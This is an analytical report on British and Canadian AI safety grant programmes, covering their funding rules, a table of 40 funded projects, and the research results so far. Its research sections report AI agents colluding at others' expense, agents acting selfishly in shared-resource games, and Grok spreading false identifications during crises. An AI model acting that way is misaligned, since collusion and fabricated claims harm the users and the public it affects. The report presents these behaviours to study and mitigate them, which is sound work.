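According to that notice, CIFAR wanted up to three networks. By November 2025 it had named two, one on each subject, and both met the membership rules. The network on Nigerian Pidgin has three members in Canada and three in Nigeria, so it did not meet the preference for a second country. CIFAR took seven months from the closing date to announce the networks, twice as long as for the first Catalyst round.

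Each safety network receives C$700,000 over two years, or C$350,000 a year. CIFAR's other Solution Networks receive less per year. A full team of six can get up to C$280,000, made up of C$60,000 for each co-director, C$25,000 for each of the four other members and C$60,000 for direct costs. But those networks run for three years, so the safety networks have a year less to build a tool and get people to use it.

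For the second Catalyst round, CIFAR offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. This was more in total than a first-round award but less each year. Computing could make up no more than 20% of the costs, or C$14,000 a year for a full award, which is too little to train a large model. Applications had one or two principal investigators, the researchers responsible for a project. Each had to be on the faculty of a Canadian university, and the lead investigator also needed expertise in the social sciences or humanities.

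CIFAR told applicants how the programme's research council and outside experts would score them:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Potential impact on society | 35% |
| Originality and significance | 25% |
| Research excellence of the applicants | 15% |
| Feasibility | 15% |
| Mix of disciplines in the team | 10% |

The scoring gave more weight to the idea than to the applicants. Impact on society was worth 35%, more than twice as much as the applicants' research records. CIFAR encouraged social scientists to work with computer scientists, but the mix of disciplines was worth only 10%, so a strong psychologist could win alone. Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto, for example, is the only person named on his project.

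CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but announced eight on 28 March 2026, three days before the deadline for projects to start. At the maximum award, eight projects would cost C$1.12m and six would cost C$840,000, so eight fits the total of over C$1m that Davidson reported. CIFAR did not explain the increase, but reviewers may have found more good proposals than expected.

The small council that scored the proposals meets monthly by video call, and its members receive a modest honorarium. When CIFAR recruited members in late 2024, it accepted short applications from anyone active in Canadian AI, in any discipline. Many of the council's members nevertheless come from Amii, Mila or Vector, as did at least one person in every winning team in the first Catalyst round. This overlap is not evidence of favouritism, but CIFAR did not explain in the second call how a council member should treat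 a colleague's proposal. Without figures for rejected applications, outsiders also cannot check whether researchers elsewhere had a fair chance.

### The total for 2025

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported that the programme awarded C$2.4m to 12 projects in 2025. The ten Catalyst Projects, at C$100,000 each, and two Solution Networks, at C$700,000 each, add up to this total.

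Davidson also wrote that CIFAR had "deployed" the money, which is too strong. The networks were two months old when her article appeared and are funded for two years, so they can hardly have spent much of their C$1.4m by then. Some of that money may not be CIFAR's, because Canada's International Development Research Centre is paying part of the cost of the Pidgin network. Brooks did not say how the two funders split that cost.

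### The 40 awards

The table below covers the 20 British awards, the ten first-round and eight second-round Catalyst Projects, and the two Solution Networks. It leaves out the Alignment Project awards, which Brooks included in a count of 16 CIFAR projects in February 2026.

The lead is the first person the funder names, and the organisation is that person's main employer. For Canadian professors, this is the university, even if they also belong to Amii, Mila or Vector. The field is the lead's discipline or, for leads outside universities, the organisation's area of work.

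The last column shows what each project tries to change, judging by its title and the funder's description in the award announcement. "Model" means work to change how an AI model or agent behaves, or to measure that behaviour so that someone can change it. "System" means the tools, data and computing around a model, including tools that check what it produces. "Institution or public" means what organisations, professions or citizens know, do or require. If a project fits more than one group, its label reflects the main thing the team planned to produce.

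| Round | Lead | Subject | Lead's field | Lead organisation | Tries to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Adel Bibi | Agents that operate computers | Computing | University (Oxford) | Model |
| UK | Alexander Babuta | AI disinformation in security incidents | Security policy | Research institute (Alan Turing Institute) | Institution or public |
| UK | Alexander Serb | AI guide for investment strategies | Engineering | University (Edinburgh) | System |
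| UK | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone | Agents in games | Computing | University (Edinburgh) | Model |
| UK | Brian Sheil | AI in the public sector | Engineering | University (Cambridge) | Institution or public |
| UK | Caitlin Bentley | Workforce skills | Education | University (King's College London) | Institution or public |
| UK | Carl Macrae | Learning from AI incidents | Organisational psychology | University (Nottingham) | Institution or public |
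| UK | Farhana Ferdousi Liza | Resilience and accountability | Computing | University (East Anglia) | Institution or public |
| UK | Gina Neff | AI safety at work | Sociology | University (Queen Mary) | Institution or public |
| UK | Haris Shuaib | Oversight of clinical language models | Health technology | Company (Newton's Tree) | System |
| UK | John Keers | AI agents in judicial decisions | Legal technology | University (Ulster) | Institution or public |
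| UK | Marios Kogias | Confidential computing for AI | Computing | University (Imperial) | System |
| UK | Martin Thomson | AI at hazardous sites | Industrial safety | Regulator (Health and Safety Executive) | Institution or public |
| UK | Mark McGill | AI in wearable devices | Computing | University (Glasgow) | Institution or public |
| UK | Michael Bronstein | Agents that check information | Computing | University (Oxford) | System |
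| UK | Nick Hawes | How AI makes hard choices | Computing | University (Oxford) | Model |
| UK | Qian Lu | Synthetic data for self-driving vehicles | Engineering | University (Coventry) | System |
| UK | Shoaib Ehsan | Locating people from images | Computing | University (Southampton) | System |
| UK | Syed A. R. Zaidi | Agents in telecoms | Engineering | University (Leeds) | Model |
| UK | Yali Du | Cooperation among agents | Computing | University (King's College London) | Model |
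| Canada, first Catalyst | Matthew Taylor | Detecting foreign interference | Computing | University (Alberta) | System |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Ebrahim Bagheri | False facts in knowledge graphs | Computing | University (Toronto) | System |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Yoshua Bengio | Explaining language models | Computing | University (Montréal) | Model |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Mijung Park | Safer image generators | Computing | University (British Columbia) | Model |
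| Canada, first Catalyst | Gillian Hadfield | Alignment through debate | Law and economics | University (Toronto, on leave) | Model |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Gauthier Gidel | Automated attacks on models | Computing | University (Montréal) | Model |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Self-driving chemistry laboratories | Chemistry | University (Toronto) | System |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Foutse Khomh | Testing multimodal models | Computing | University (Polytechnique Montréal) | Model |
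| Canada, first Catalyst | Jackie Chi Kit Cheung | Control of AI coding tools | Computing | University (McGill) | System |
| Canada, first Catalyst | Sheila McIlraith | Formal rules for agents | Computing | University (Toronto) | Model |
| Canada, Solution Network | Ebrahim Bagheri | Fake evidence in court | Computing | University (Toronto) | System |
| Canada, Solution Network | Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari | Bias against Nigerian Pidgin | Computing | University (York) | Model |
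| Canada, second Catalyst | Jean-François Godbout | Misinformation and AI literacy | Political science | University (Montréal) | Institution or public |
| Canada, second Catalyst | Victoria Lemieux | Indigenous governance of AI | Information studies | University (British Columbia) | Institution or public |
| Canada, second Catalyst | Clemens Possnig | Democratic alignment | Economics | University (Waterloo) | Model |
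| Canada, second Catalyst | Semra Sevi | Chatbots and political attitudes | Political science | University (Toronto) | Institution or public |
| Canada, second Catalyst | Matt Ratto | Social context in language models | Information studies | University (Toronto) | Model |
| Canada, second Catalyst | Jesse Perla | Certifying AI for professional roles | Economics | University (British Columbia) | Institution or public |
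| Canada, second Catalyst | Michael Inzlicht | Artificial empathy in healthcare | Psychology | University (Toronto) | Institution or public |
| Canada, second Catalyst | Seth Wynes | Safeguards against AI persuasion | Geography | University (Waterloo) | System |

Twenty-three of the 40 project leads work in computing or engineering, and 13 are social scientists, counting law and economics, psychology, information studies, education and security policy. The other four work in chemistry, health technology, legal technology and industrial safety. Fourteen projects focus on models, 12 on the systems around them and 14 on institutions or the public.

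Some of these classifications could go the other way. Bengio's project trains a model to give better explanations, but it eventually aims to produce a separate monitor for agents, which would count as a system. Zaidi's might count as work on telecoms networks instead of the agents in them. Bentley works on AI education, which is about as close to computing as it is to social science, and the title of Liza's project provides little information about the work. Reclassifying any of these would change the totals by one or two.

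### Spread and concentration

Sixteen organisations, 13 of them universities, lead the 20 projects that Britain funded. Oxford leads three, and Edinburgh and King's College London lead two each. The three organisations that are not universities are the company Newton's Tree, the Alan Turing Institute, and the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

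The list of funded projects is less varied than the applicants were. Businesses could apply, but only one project has a company as its lead. Other companies are partners, such as Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics on Bentley's project. No campaign group, union or community organisation leads a project. The institute had hoped to find groups it knew little about, but judging by the project leads, it mostly found university departments.

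Eight Canadian universities lead all 20 Canadian awards. Toronto leads eight, if Hadfield is counted while on leave, and British Columbia and Montréal lead three each. Those three universities lead 14 of the 20 awards, while the top three in Britain lead seven. Canada has fewer large research universities than Britain, so some concentration was likely. The rules added to it by requiring principal investigators on second-round Catalyst Projects to be university faculty, so companies could not lead them.

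Two researchers appear on CIFAR's lists more than once. Ebrahim Bagheri leads a first-round Catalyst Project and co-directs the network on court evidence. Zhijing Jin co-leads Ratto's project and holds one of the alignment awards.

### Which disciplines won

All ten teams in the first Catalyst round include at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and a chair leads nine of them. Bagheri leads the tenth, on which Jian Tang of Mila is the Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Eight of the ten leads are in computing, and seven of those eight are chairs. None of the projects mainly aims to change an institution or the public. The closest is probably Taylor's tool, which is meant for civil society organisations.

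Social scientists lead all eight projects in the second round, and the only chairs, Jin and Kevin Leyton-Brown, are team members. This was a result of the eligibility rule, so it is not evidence that reviewers' preferences changed. Reviewers could still choose the kind of project. Five of the eight they chose aim at institutions or the public, two aim to change how language models behave, and one tests an automated safeguard. No philosopher or historian leads a project, although the call mentioned both disciplines.

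In Britain, 13 of the 20 project leads are in computing or engineering and only four are social scientists. This is more surprising because the call was about society and the institute excluded work on models. The table overstates the gap because it counts one person per project. The philosopher Ruth Chang co-leads Hawes's project, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, co-leads Ehsan's. Engineers and computer scientists also lead three of the nine British projects that aim at institutions or the public.

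Across the two countries, however, the discipline of a project's lead largely predicts its target. Nine of the 13 projects led by social scientists aim at institutions or the public, compared with three of the 23 led by researchers in computing and engineering. A funder that wants to learn how courts or workplaces cope with AI could therefore simply restrict who may lead projects, as CIFAR did in its second round.

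Five of the British projects are listed in the table as model work, but that does not mean the institute broke its rule each time. Three mainly measure how agents behave. The other two, the game-playing and hard-choices projects, had the weakest claim to be systemic.

### When the projects end

Neither funder published a start date for each award, so the end dates below are estimates based on the announcements and the length of the grants.

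| Round | Awards | Probable start | Probable end |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK seed grants | 20 | February to spring 2025 | February to spring 2026 |
| Canada, first Catalyst round | 10 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| Canada, Solution Networks | 2 | November 2025 | November 2027 |
| Canada, second Catalyst round | 8 | By 31 March 2026 | By the end of March 2028 |

Thirty of the 40 projects should therefore have finished by October 2026. The British dates are the firmest because extensions were banned. The first Catalyst projects may have run late if their postdoctoral researchers took time to arrive.

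A finished project has not necessarily published its results. Journals can take a year or more to review a paper, and British teams did not have to make their final reports to funders public. It is reasonable to expect preprints, datasets or software from most of the 30 by now, but not a full set of journal articles. The networks are less than halfway through. The second-round Catalyst teams are about six months in, and their first written reports are not due until 2027, although CIFAR expects them to present their work at its annual meeting in autumn 2026. Readers can conclude very little about them from a lack of publications so far.

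Many of the winners publish a great deal, much of it unrelated to these grants. A 2025 paper by Bengio or Bronstein could be on the subject of an award and still come from earlier work that someone else funded. The following sections therefore count only traced outputs, which are papers, reports, datasets or tools that credit the grant itself or that the funder or project team attributes to it.

This rule will miss some results, because researchers forget to thank small funders or publish after everyone has stopped checking. It can also give a grant too much credit, since academics often thank several funders for one paper, even those who paid for very little of it. But it prevents a funder from getting credit for everything its grant holders write, and it excludes work that CIFAR promotes but that is not one of the 40 awards. In her review of 2025, Davidson highlighted Mila's AI Safety Studio,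 which works on the risks of companion chatbots, and a Vector Institute study of 11 AI models. Neither is among the 12 projects that CIFAR announced that year.

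## Funded research on how AI agents decide and interact

Nine of the 40 projects, five British and four Canadian, study AI agents or how AI systems should make choices for people. Researchers on two of the British projects, at King's College London and the University of Leeds, have published three papers that credit a grant. The King's paper has the clearest result. In its simulations, selfish agents took over when large groups shared something valuable, and the groups did badly.

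### What goes wrong when agents meet

Some problems with AI agents appear only when many agents share the same systems, even if each does exactly what its user asked. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that can handle a limited number of requests. Each user's assistant does better by sending more of them, but if every assistant does this, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants cannot negotiate with one another, and they act too quickly for users to approve each request. In a similar case that has already happened, programs collecting training data for language models knocked small code-hosting sites offline by sending too much traffic.

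*Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways in which groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal have different information. In a mobile network, one agent might reserve radio spectrum using local readings while another follows a plan based on different readings, causing calls to drop. Conflict happens when agents want different things. Collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, for example by keeping prices high.

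Testing one agent at a time will not reveal most of these failures, so the British funding call included research on infrastructure for agents.

### Selfish agents in large groups

Yali Du's project at King's College London examines whether groups of agents cooperate when each agent would gain by acting selfishly. Du, Richard Willis and their colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, smaller and cheaper models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

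The researchers asked a model to describe a strategy in plain English and then turn it into a short program that played the game, instead of asking the model to choose a move in every round. Running hundreds of players therefore took few resources, and a developer could read a strategy before anyone used it. Half of the strategies came from prompts that told the model to put the group first ("collective"), and half from prompts that told it to put its own interests first ("selfish"). The team collected 512 of each kind from each model for each of three games, or 9,216 in total.

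The first was the public goods game. Each player has one point and can keep it or put it into a shared pot. The pot doubles, and all the players get an equal share, including those who put nothing in. In a group of four, if everyone contributes, each player gets 2 points. If one player keeps their point, that player gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. If nobody contributes, everyone has only 1. A player always scores more by keeping the point, but the group scores most when everyone contributes.

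In the second game, everyone receives two points if at least half of the group gives up one point to prevent a disaster. The third involves a shared resource, such as a forest, which grows back if players harvest with restraint but disappears permanently if they all harvest heavily at once. Each game lasted 20 rounds. Players knew how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones.

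Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who started with different models and attitudes. After each set of games, every user compared results with a randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying was 50% if the two were equally successful and at most 73% if the other user was far more successful. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows average results for the last 100 generations, where 0% is the worst total a group could earn and 100% is the best.

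| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In the public goods game, the score is the share of players who contribute, which was only about one in 25 in groups of 64. The 23% score in the disaster game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed. Groups that just miss the threshold score worst, because their contributions achieve nothing. In the resource game, groups of 64 harvested about 2.4 times the original stock over the 20 rounds, out of a possible 10.5 times.

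Part of the collapse comes from the rules of the games rather than the models. In the public goods game, the pot doubles whatever the size of the group, so a player who contributes a point gets half of it back in a group of four but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64. A cooperating player therefore loses almost twice as much in the larger group. This is realistic for many shared services, where one user's restraint makes hardly any difference, but it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more agents from the effect of a weaker incentive to cooperate. Small groups also help cooperation because a few will consist entirely of cooperators by chance. These cooperators do well, and other users copy them.

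The models also differed. In groups built from a single model's strategies, Gemini did well in the public goods game even if every player was selfish, while GPT groups with a selfish majority scored close to the minimum. In the resource game, however, groups of 64 Gemini players reached only 50% even when all had collective strategies. A developer who tested only groups of four would have missed this, because Gemini did well at that size whatever the mix of attitudes.

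The simulations are much simpler than the real world. Players have two possible moves, cannot communicate or build a reputation, and keep the same strategy throughout a game. Users care only about their scores, so they have no brand loyalty and can switch freely. The results also changed with how strongly users favoured success, although larger groups remained riskier. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast. They advise designers of multi-agent systems to add something that supports cooperation, such as reputations, a way to communicate or limits on what agents can do. This seems right, since copying whatever earned the most made things worse in the simulations.

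The paper credits EPSRC grant UKRI849 and does not name the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is almost certainly the institute's award, because Du leads the project, the subject matches, and the Leeds award has a nearby number, UKRI851. The method is older than the grant. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which credits other funders, the team had already asked models to write strategies for two-player games. The paper that credits UKRI849 extended this work to groups of up to 256.

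### Agents that run a mobile network

Unlike the agents at King's, which compete, those in the Leeds project are supposed to work as a team. Syed Ali Raza Zaidi, Zeinab Nezami and Maryam Hafeez study open radio access networks, which are mobile networks built from separate parts that can come from different suppliers and be controlled by software. Their system has five agents. The first proposes plans, the second chooses one and coordinates the work, the third decides how to share network capacity, the fourth writes the code and the fifth checks it.

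The researchers gave each agent a "persona", a set of instructions about its priorities and style. For example, one planner avoids risk and another looks for creative solutions. The researchers wanted to find out how each persona affects its agent and the rest of the team.

In *Decision-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Persona-Driven Multi-Agent Systems in O-RAN*, Nezami, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent one of three personas and tested all 243 combinations on two tasks: saving energy while allocating radio capacity, and moving users between parts of the network to balance the load. Telling the coordinator to think strategically helped most, raising its average score by 13.9 percentage points over the default. Telling the planner to be creative hurt most, lowering its score by 14.3 points.

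The effects on the rest of the team are more relevant to systemic safety. The strategic coordinator raised the average score of all five agents by about 6 points. When the researchers told the capacity agent to maximise efficiency, its score rose by 11.3 points, but the other agents' scores fell by an average of 1.25 points. Testing only the capacity agent would not have revealed this drop.

These numbers may be unreliable because GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, both ran the agents and graded most of their work. A model that grades its own output may miss the mistakes it tends to make. One checking agent received exactly 0.50 on all three measures of how well it followed its instructions. Nezami and colleagues interpreted this as the agent abandoning its persona, but it could also mean that the grader had too little information and chose the middle of the scale.

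The system also revised its code up to three times, and the average quality score rose from 72.5 to 83.4 out of 100. Most of the gain came from the score for formal guarantees, such as type safety and error handling, which rose from 56.9 to 94. The score for how the code behaved when it ran, which is probably the most important one for a phone network, stayed at about 59.

The 2025 Leeds paper used an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with 32 combinations of personas, five questions and five runs. The checking agent's average score was about 10 in the first run and between 46 and 48 in later ones. The paper also reports a median of 1 and a lowest score of 5 for the first run, which cannot both be right if they describe the same scores. The best combinations often included the creative planner, which had the worst result in the 2026 paper. These results do not directly contradict each other, because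 the papers used different models and measures, and in 2026 the creative planner hardly affected code quality. But a network operator could not use the papers to decide which persona is safe.

The researchers ran their experiments offline, so the results do not show how the agents would perform on a live network. But the 2026 paper has co-authors from Ericsson, Amazon Web Services and GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, so companies that could use the tests already know about them.

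### Agents that use computers and play games

Adel Bibi, Philip Torr and Adam Mahdi at Oxford are studying agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, for example to send emails, book travel or make bank payments. In *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, published by Oxford's Department of Engineering Science, Bibi said the project aims to create new ways of evaluating these agents, identify their risks and work towards certification. In machine learning, certification usually means a mathematical guarantee that a system's behaviour will stay within stated limits under stated conditions. Such a guarantee is difficult to give for an agent that can open any program and read any web page, because nobody can list all the situations it might meet.

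Four searches by investigator, title and funder turned up no paper, dataset or tool that credits this grant.

The Edinburgh project, led by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone with Vaishak Belle and Shay B. Cohen, uses games to study whether agents compete or collude without being designed to. It complements the work at King's, where large groups of agents did badly mainly because too few cooperated. Simply training agents to cooperate more might make collusion easier, and in a market, cooperation between sellers' agents can hurt customers. A single search found no output from the Edinburgh project, which is weak evidence that none exists.

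### Choices with no best option

Nick Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher who teaches law, lead the third Oxford project. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, most AI systems assume that when someone compares two options, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang calls this the trichotomy assumption. She believes there is a fourth possibility, parity, in which a person can compare two options but neither is better and they are not equally good.

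*Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, uses the example of choosing between becoming a commercial lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Suppose Maya has an offer of each job, knows all she needs to know about both, and thinks neither is better. If the jobs were equally good, any small improvement to one, such as an extra £500 a year for the law job, would make it the better choice. Maya would probably find the choice just as hard as before, which suggests that the jobs were not equal.

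Perhaps she cannot compare them at all. But she can easily compare the law job with an insecure, badly paid, dull philosophy job, and the law job is better. Now imagine improving that philosophy job a little at a time until it becomes the one she was offered. It is hard to believe that any one small step would make the two jobs impossible to compare. The remaining possibility is that they are comparable and on a par.

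An AI system that gives each option a single score cannot represent this. Either one job already scores higher or the two are tied, and any improvement breaks a tie. If both jobs score 80, for example, the extra £500 might raise the law job to 80.1.

Some philosophers reject parity, either because they think one job is better and Maya cannot tell which, or because they think "better" is a vague word and there is no fact about which job is better in close cases. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Chang separates parity from vagueness by arguing that it is never acceptable in itself to pick arbitrarily between options on a par. Maya should instead decide what she wants to stand for. If she commits to philosophy, that commitment gives her a new reason to choose it.

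In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang welcomed the prospect of machines helping people with decisions about careers, marriage and public spending. But if people have to make the commitment in a hard choice themselves, a machine that picks the job with the higher score has taken over a decision that belongs to them, which is why the project is about AI safety. Chang proposes that a machine should stop when it reaches a hard choice and wait for a person to decide. In recruitment, for example, the system would flag two very different candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee would decide which values matter most. The committee's decision would also shape how the system handles later cases. The team is developing a prototype app that does something similar for personal decisions.

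*AI Agents and Hard Choices* contains two objections to this proposal. The first is that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them, although it cannot recognise hard choices either. The second is that a system that keeps stopping to ask a person may no longer be worth having. This second objection is weak in recruitment, where a committee is already involved and has time to talk. It is much stronger for the agents in the King's study, which act too fast for anyone to approve each move. People could still make their commitments in advance, when they write an agent's instructions, but they would have to predict which hard choices the agent will face.

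Another practical difficulty is that the system has to tell a hard choice from one where it lacks information, because more research would help only in the second case. If it confuses the two, it will either interrupt people constantly or decide things it should have left to them.

Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the work as a one-year project that uses simplified "toy" models. Two searches for academic papers and one web search found no paper that credits the grant, and therefore no published test of whether a system can reliably recognise hard choices.

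### Canadian work on rules, values and votes

The four Canadian projects are about how agents could learn what people want from them. The announcements by Brooks and Davidson describe only the teams' plans, not results.

Sheila McIlraith's project at the University of Toronto writes down how AI agents should act in "Desired Behavior Specifications", from which a computer can derive rules that people can also read. One aim is to build a system that extracts such rules from a training manual. For instance, a shop's manual might say that a manager must approve refunds over C$200. The formal rule would be that no refund above that amount can come before an approval, and a simple program could check every refund against it.

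The advantage of a formal rule over asking a language model to "follow the manual" is that someone can inspect the rule and see exactly when an agent broke it. But manuals also tell staff to be reasonable or use their judgment, which is hard to turn into formal rules. If a system extracts a rule wrongly, the agent could also break the shop's policy while passing every check. Bengio's project takes a different approach to the same problem and aims to build a guardrail that monitors agents.

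Gillian Hadfield wants to use debate to assess and improve how well agents reason about norms (what a community expects and forbids) in cases that rules do not settle. In a typical AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which was more convincing. Hadfield's agents learn by trial and reward alongside other agents. She starts from the premise that people disagree about values, and that societies have built institutions, such as courts, to settle these disagreements without making everyone agree. An agent that can predict how such an institution would rule could avoid violating norms in situations its developer never considered.

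The weakness of debate is that it rewards whatever convinces the judge. Someone can check the answer to a sum afterwards, but if two systems argue about whether a joke was cruel, there may be nothing to check except the judge's opinion, and a more skilful debater could win with the worse case. Hadfield's project will have to show that the agents get better at understanding norms, not only at arguing about them.

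Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager at the University of Waterloo and Rohit Lamba at Cornell University want communities to have a say in how language models behave. Simple rankings of a model's answers show which one a person prefers, but not how strongly they prefer it. One of the team's techniques is quadratic voting, in which people spend a fixed budget of credits on votes, and the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes. One vote takes 1 credit, for example, and four take 16.

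Suppose three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Cal, each have 25 credits to spend on several questions about a community chatbot. The first question is whether the chatbot should refuse to make jokes about religion. Ana cares a great deal, so she spends 16 credits on four votes in favour. Ben and Cal mildly oppose the rule, and each spends 1 credit on one vote against it. The rule passes by four votes to two, although it would have lost by two to one in an ordinary vote. Ben and Cal each have 24 credits left for the questions they care about, while Ana has 9.

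The rising price of each extra vote makes it harder for Ana to outvote the others. If every vote cost 1 credit, she could buy 25 votes, and Ben and Cal would need to spend 13 credits each to beat her. Under quadratic voting, her whole budget buys only five votes. But the system fails if people can pretend to be several voters. If Ana opened 16 accounts and spent 1 credit from each, she would get 16 votes for 16 credits, which would buy only four votes from a single account. This would be a serious problem for an AI company that collected votes online, where opening an account is easy. Davidson wrote that the team intends to protect its methods against strategic manipulation, but she did not describe how, or how the result of a vote would change a model's behavior.

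Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto think current models are "sociologically naïve", meaning they have learned facts about society but not how its institutions work. Suppose a man tells a school's chatbot that he is a pupil's father and asks for her new address. A model that has learned mainly from patterns in text may treat this as an ordinary request from a polite parent. A school secretary would know that the school has to check before giving out the address, because parents sometimes separate and a court may have limited one parent's contact.

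Ratto studies information and technology, and Jin is a computer scientist who also holds an Alignment Project award for work on game theory. They plan to build agents with separate components for causal reasoning, so that an agent considers what an action would lead to in a particular institution. This could catch mistakes that a list of rules would miss, but it will be hard to test because customs differ between schools, hospitals and courts, and between schools in different countries. An agent that handles one of them well may still get the others wrong.

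## Funded research on false information, persuasion and biased moderation

The two programmes overlap most on false information. Seven of Canada's 20 awards, including both Solution Networks, concern false information, AI persuasion or software that moderates speech, compared with two of Britain's 20. The Canadian teams are mostly building tools or running experiments, while the main British result so far is a report advising officials, regulators and AI companies.

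The end dates below are estimates, on the same basis as those for each round as a whole.

| Lead | Round | What the team planned to produce | Intended users | Probable end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Babuta | UK | Study of AI disinformation in security incidents | Government, regulators, AI companies | Spring 2026 |
| Michael Bronstein | UK | Tools for judging how reliable content is | The public | Spring 2026 |
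| Matthew Taylor | Canada, first Catalyst | CIPHER, which detects foreign interference | Civil society organisations | June 2026 |
| Ebrahim Bagheri | Canada, first Catalyst | Defences against false facts in knowledge graphs | Developers of search tools and chatbots | June 2026 |
| Ebrahim Bagheri and Maura Grossman | Canada, Solution Network | Free tool for spotting fake evidence | Litigants and court officers | November 2027 |
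| Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and Blessing Ogbuokiri | Canada, Solution Network | Tests and an audit toolkit for Nigerian Pidgin | Developers and policymakers | November 2027 |
| Jean-François Godbout | Canada, second Catalyst | Experiments on correcting false beliefs, and teaching materials | The Canadian public | By March 2028 |
| Semra Sevi | Canada, second Catalyst | Experiment on repeated chatbot conversations | None named | By March 2028 |
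| Seth Wynes | Canada, second Catalyst | Tests of safeguards against biased AI information | Governments that consult the public | By March 2028 |

### How AI makes a crisis worse

The Alan Turing Institute's project starts from a case in the English town of Southport. In July 2024, a 17-year-old born in Wales murdered three girls there. Before the facts about him were known, people online claimed that he was a Muslim asylum seeker named "Ali Al-Shakati", according to *AI kontra dezinformacja*, an article from the Polish news site DI. Days of riots followed.

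Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald published their report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, on 10 February 2026. It can be traced to the systemic safety grants because Stockwell (2025) had named them as the project's funder in *Meta Oversight Board*, his evidence to the board that reviews Meta's decisions about content. According to Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, the researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and ran a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI helped to spread false or inflammatory material.

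*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) traces such material from its makers, through the accounts and websites that spread it, to its audience. After the Southport murders, people used AI to make songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the killer. After the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image drew more than 10 million views and supported an antisemitic story that Israeli intelligence had organised the attack.

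Some false information spreads because people can make money from it. Channel3Now, the website that first published the false name after the Southport attack, came from a provider that "markets itself as using AI to generate content for users seeking passive income", according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. After a driver hit people at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, fake accounts posted 40% of the speculation that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker, and Stockwell thinks the aim was to earn advertising income from the attention.

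Chatbots can give readers false information even when no one intends to deceive them. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, wrongly identified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, it named an innocent person as the killer. Members of the public also used AI to sharpen the FBI's blurry photographs of a suspect in that shooting, and the software added false details, including the shape of his face.

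These cases show that AI can do harm in a crisis, but not how much difference it makes. The researchers collected crises in which AI played a part, so their list cannot show how often crises happen without AI, or what would have happened at Southport without it. A parliamentary inquiry blamed the rumours on the lack of facts about the suspect, and a person could have typed the false name as easily as a program could. The Liverpool figure concerns fake accounts, which people can also run without AI.

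Stockwell said in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* that there was no evidence that AI had directly influenced an election result, and that only 4–5% of the disinformation around the 2024 European elections came from AI tools. That figure is more than two years old, and the tools have improved since. He also told Meta's board that, according to another analysis, violent and xenophobic AI material was three times as likely to be viewed during the Southport riots as material made without AI. If that is right, AI material could account for a small share of content but a larger share of views, though views alone do not show that anyone acted on it.

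The researchers want the government to decide in advance how serious an AI-driven rumour must be before officials intervene, and to agree with AI companies how they will share data in a crisis. They want chatbots to warn users who ask about an event that is still unfolding. They also asked Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to examine the advertising money behind false news as part of a consultation planned for the summer of 2026.

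The advertising proposal has the best evidence behind it, because people have little reason to run a site like Channel3Now once the income stops. It would do nothing about the pro-Kremlin network, whose motive is political. A company could add the chatbot warning cheaply and without retraining a model, but the wrong answer would still appear below it.

A government plan also has to overcome distrust of the government. *Community leaders 'can help debunk false claims' after attacks* (Milmo and Halliday, 2025) reported on an earlier study by the same Turing Institute centre, co-written by Stockwell. The study found that trust in the government and the police was so low that officials needed community leaders and other independent voices to repeat their corrections. Such people are hard to recruit during a riot, so a crisis plan would need to involve them beforehand.

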